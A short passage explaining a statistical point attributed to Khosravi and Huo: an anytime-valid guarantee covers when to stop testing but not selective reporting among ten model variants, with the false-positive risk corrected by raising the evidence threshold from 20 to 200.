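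Khosravi and Huo add that a guarantee that holds at every look covers the choice of when to stop, but not which variant to publish. Suppose a company tests ten variants against the current best model and reports only the one with the largest fund. If none of them is better, the chance that at least one fund reaches 20 can be as high as 50%. A reader who knows about all ten can bring this down to at most 5% by raising the threshold to 200.
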